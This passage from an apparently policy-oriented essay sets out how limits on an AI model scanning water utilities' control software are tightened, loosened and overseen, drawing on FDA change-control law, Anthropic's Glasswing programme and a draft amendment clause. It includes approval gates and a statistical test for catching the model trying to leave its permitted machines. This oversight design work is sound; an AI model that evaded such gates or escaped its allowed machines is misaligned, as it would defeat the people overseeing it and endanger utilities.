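These figures are invented, and they count every loosening as a loss, even though some limits should be loosened. The value of requiring approval depends on whether the approver can tell justified proposals from unjustified ones, since a coin toss would block both equally often. Suppose half the proposals are justified, and the approver accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The limit is still loosened 27% of the time, but the chance that it is loosened for a bad reason is only about 5%, compared with 13% for a coin toss.

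AI companies have weakened or dropped promises when no one else had to approve the change. In 2023, seven leading companies made pledges at the White House to test powerful models before releasing them. By 2025 most had "quietly walked them back", according to the Tech Policy Press commentary *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. Anthropic at least announced the change when it dropped its pledge to pause.

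### Tighten at once, loosen later

An asymmetric rule lets the organisers tighten a limit immediately but loosen one only between stages, after they have published their reasons and someone outside the project has agreed. In the water trial, each three-week period between reviews would be a stage.

The rule is based on the difference between mistakes that only waste work and irreversible ones. The wait also puts time between the decision and the bad week that prompted it.

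U.S. law similarly lets the Secretary of Health propose a ban on a medical device and, if the device poses an unreasonable, direct and substantial danger, put the ban into effect on the day the proposal is published. The Secretary must notify the manufacturer beforehand, offer an informal hearing afterwards, and then affirm, modify or revoke the ban. Clinical researchers may also change a trial without prior approval to remove an immediate hazard.

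One objection is that the rule locks in mistakes. If a badly drafted limit stops the model from reading the shared control software, the utilities may lose up to three weeks, a quarter of the trial, before anyone can correct it. Shorter stages would help, but they would also give the developer more chances to ask for changes. A quick way to clarify limits is better, because many drafting mistakes are ambiguities that the safety officer can settle in a day.

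The rule can also hurt participants who depend on the model. A utility that loses access halfway through checking a serious flaw may be worse off than if it had never joined. And because limits are easy to tighten and slow to loosen, after several months the model could be allowed to do almost nothing. To prevent these problems, an emergency tightening should lapse at the next review unless the safety officer confirms it, and the utilities should be able to finish urgent repairs in the meantime.

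A safety officer who can veto changes to the limits has a reason to refuse too often, because they would be blamed for a flood but get no credit for an efficient trial. This is a real drawback but a limited one, since refusing to loosen a limit doesn't stop the trial and only leaves the agreed terms in place. Medical device law suggests a way to resolve a deadlock. Once the government and a manufacturer have agreed on a binding plan for a clinical trial, both must consent in writing to any change. The one exception is when a substantial scientific problem arises. A senior official can then change the plan without the manufacturer's consent, but must first document the problem at a meeting with the manufacturer and must give the decision in writing. A pilot could give a named person a similarly narrow power to overrule the safety officer.

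### When secrecy was the danger

A change that Anthropic made in May 2026 is awkward for the asymmetric rule, because it loosened a limit and probably made bystanders safer.

When Project Glasswing began, its members could not freely tell outsiders what Mythos Preview had found. Findings stayed inside the programme or went to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported that members asked for assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them, so Anthropic wrote confidentiality into their agreements.

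Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, told Anthropic that this secrecy was dangerous. In a letter his office published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he argued that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller organisations that rely on similar software. The 30 water utilities would be in this position if they found a flaw in control software that other towns also use.

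Anthropic began telling members about the change the week before announcing it on 18 May. Members could now generally say that they belonged to Glasswing and, at their own discretion, share findings, tools and code with others, including other companies' security teams, regulators, the press and the public. They still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, under which people who find a flaw give the affected system's owner time to fix it before publishing details.

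People disagreed about why Anthropic loosened the rule. The company said the programme had matured. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, although its release doesn't date the letter. The Next Web thought the change matched what financial regulators had been urging in private. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) reported that Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology found it "more believable" that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI's launch of Daybreak. If Zhang was right, competition pushed Anthropic towards a better rule, so a developer that loosens a limit under pressure isn't necessarily wrong to do so.

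Zhang also criticised the new wording, saying that "at its own discretion" left a major grey area because no law or industry convention governs how a member uses that discretion, and outsiders can't easily know who else has the same flaw. In the water trial, one utility might tell a newspaper about a flaw before the supplier had repaired it, which would put the other 29 at risk. A better rule would specify who may hear about a flaw and when.

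Under a strict asymmetric rule, Glasswing's members would have had to wait for the next stage and an outsider's consent before warning anyone. The rule works for limits on what people do with a model but works badly for limits on what they may tell others about a danger. A pilot should therefore permit such warnings from the first day.

### Writing the changes before the trial

Organisers can avoid some arguments about loosening limits by deciding in advance which changes they will make and what evidence will trigger them. The FDA takes this approach to medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers want to improve the software after it goes on sale, but many improvements would normally need a new application to the agency. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, with its original application.

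The plan describes the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains that the manufacturer should list each change separately, give a reason for it, and fix the criteria that the changed device has to meet. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA must authorise the plan before the manufacturer makes any change under it. After that, the manufacturer needs no new application as long as it follows the plan exactly. If it deviates, it has to apply again, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

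Two conditions in the statute would be worth copying. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell a poor product on the promise of improving it. Second, when the FDA judges whether a later device is equivalent to an earlier one, it must compare it with the earlier device as it was before any planned changes. Otherwise, each version could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent. Whoever approves changes to a pilot's limits should similarly compare every proposal with the original limits, since several small loosenings can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

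The water trial's plan might say that an engineer must approve every exploit the model runs on an isolated test controller during the first stage. If the model completes 200 runs without trying to leave a listed machine, engineers may approve runs in batches from the second stage. If it then tries to leave even once, they return to approving each run individually. With 95% confidence, 200 runs without an attempt show only that the model tries to leave in fewer than about 1.5% of runs. That is enough evidence to relax approval for an isolated test controller, but far too little for a pump that supplies a town.

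Such a plan also weakens the objection to the veto, because the safety officer only has to check whether the trial met the conditions. But it covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and changes are easier to foresee for software that reads heart scans than for a general-purpose model. The FDA's experts review the manufacturer's criteria, while a pilot's developer could set itself an easy test unless someone competent reviews the plan first.

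### Who changed what in 2026

The year's other changes varied most in how much warning people got.

| Date | Change | Kind | Who decided | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | OpenAI's contract with the Department of War gains a surveillance ban | Tightening | Both parties | Both agreed to it |
| 2 June | About 150 organisations join Glasswing | New users | Anthropic, after talks with members and the US government | Announced that day |
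| 9 June | Mythos 5 succeeds Mythos Preview in Glasswing | New model | Anthropic | Announced on release |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tightening | The Commerce Department | None |
| 6 October | Verified defenders get fewer blocks and access to Mythos | Loosening | Anthropic | Plans published on 21 August |
| November | Mythos 5.2 joins the access tiers | New model | Anthropic, after three outside groups tested it | Announced on release |
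| By 1 December | Verified US public-sector teams get Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud | New users | Anthropic | Announced on release |
| 15 December | Defense Access stops accepting API keys | Tightening | Anthropic | On the help page by early December |

The October loosening came closest to following the asymmetric rule. Anthropic gave its reasons more than six weeks ahead and began with products that return only a finished result, such as a repair, before giving more people direct access to Mythos. Help Net Security reported that existing members of its verification programme kept their settings for older models. No one outside Anthropic had the power to refuse the change.

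By contrast, the government's order against Anthropic tightened limits at once, as the asymmetric rule allows, but without public reasons. Six days later, a bipartisan group of House members was still asking why the administration had acted and whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*).

Anthropic tightened its data retention rule in June, then relaxed it for some customers in September. Smaller changes can go unnoticed. In early December, the help page for Anthropic's verification programme was still marked "Updated October 6, 2026", although it listed a model from November. A participant who checked only the date would have missed any changes made after it.

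### An amendment clause for the water trial

The organisers could put the following eight lines into the agreement before the first scan.

> 1. Nobody may loosen the bans on touching another company's network and on changing a running pump until the trial ends.

Twelve weeks without an incident could not show that lifting these bans is safe, so there is no point in debating them at every review.

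> 2. The developer or the safety officer may tighten any limit immediately, but must give every utility the reason in writing the same day. The utilities may finish urgent repairs unless the reason for the change makes this unsafe. The change lapses at the next review unless the safety officer hears the utilities' views and confirms it.

Requiring a written reason for a change lets a utility challenge it. If the change also lapses automatically, a hasty decision made in week two will not stay in force just because nobody reviewed it.

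> 3. The developer may loosen a limit only at the start of a stage. It must publish the proposal and its reasons a week earlier, and the safety officer must agree in writing after comparing the proposal with the limits in force on the first day of the trial. If the trial plan already describes the change, the officer checks only whether the trial has met the plan's conditions.

Publishing a change to the limits gives customers and the software's supplier, who don't take part in the reviews, a week to object. Comparing the current limits with those from the first day shows whether they have gradually weakened.

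> 4. The developer may not repeat a refused proposal without new evidence.

A complaint from the sales department is not new evidence, but a month of logs might be.

> 5. The safety officer may clarify a limit at any time. A clarification that permits an act counts as loosening the limit if a careful reader of the old text would have thought the act was forbidden.

Engineers get quick answers to honest questions, and the developer can't get a new permission by calling it an explanation.

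> 6. A new utility or a replacement model may join only at the start of a stage, with the safety officer's agreement. A replacement model must first repeat the original model's tests on isolated controllers.

If the current model turns out to be unsafe, the developer can suspend it under line 2 while it tests the replacement. The utilities go without the model for some days, but they don't receive an untested one during an emergency.

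> 7. No limit prevents anyone from warning the supplier, a regulator or another user of the software about a flaw. The warning may not contain a working exploit.

The lesson from Glasswing is to name the recipients instead of letting each utility choose them, and to exclude the press until the supplier has had time to fix the flaw.

> 8. Nobody may change this clause or dismiss the safety officer during the trial. If the officer can't continue, the utilities choose a successor.

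Without this line, a developer could remove the need for the officer's consent on Monday and loosen whatever it liked on Tuesday.
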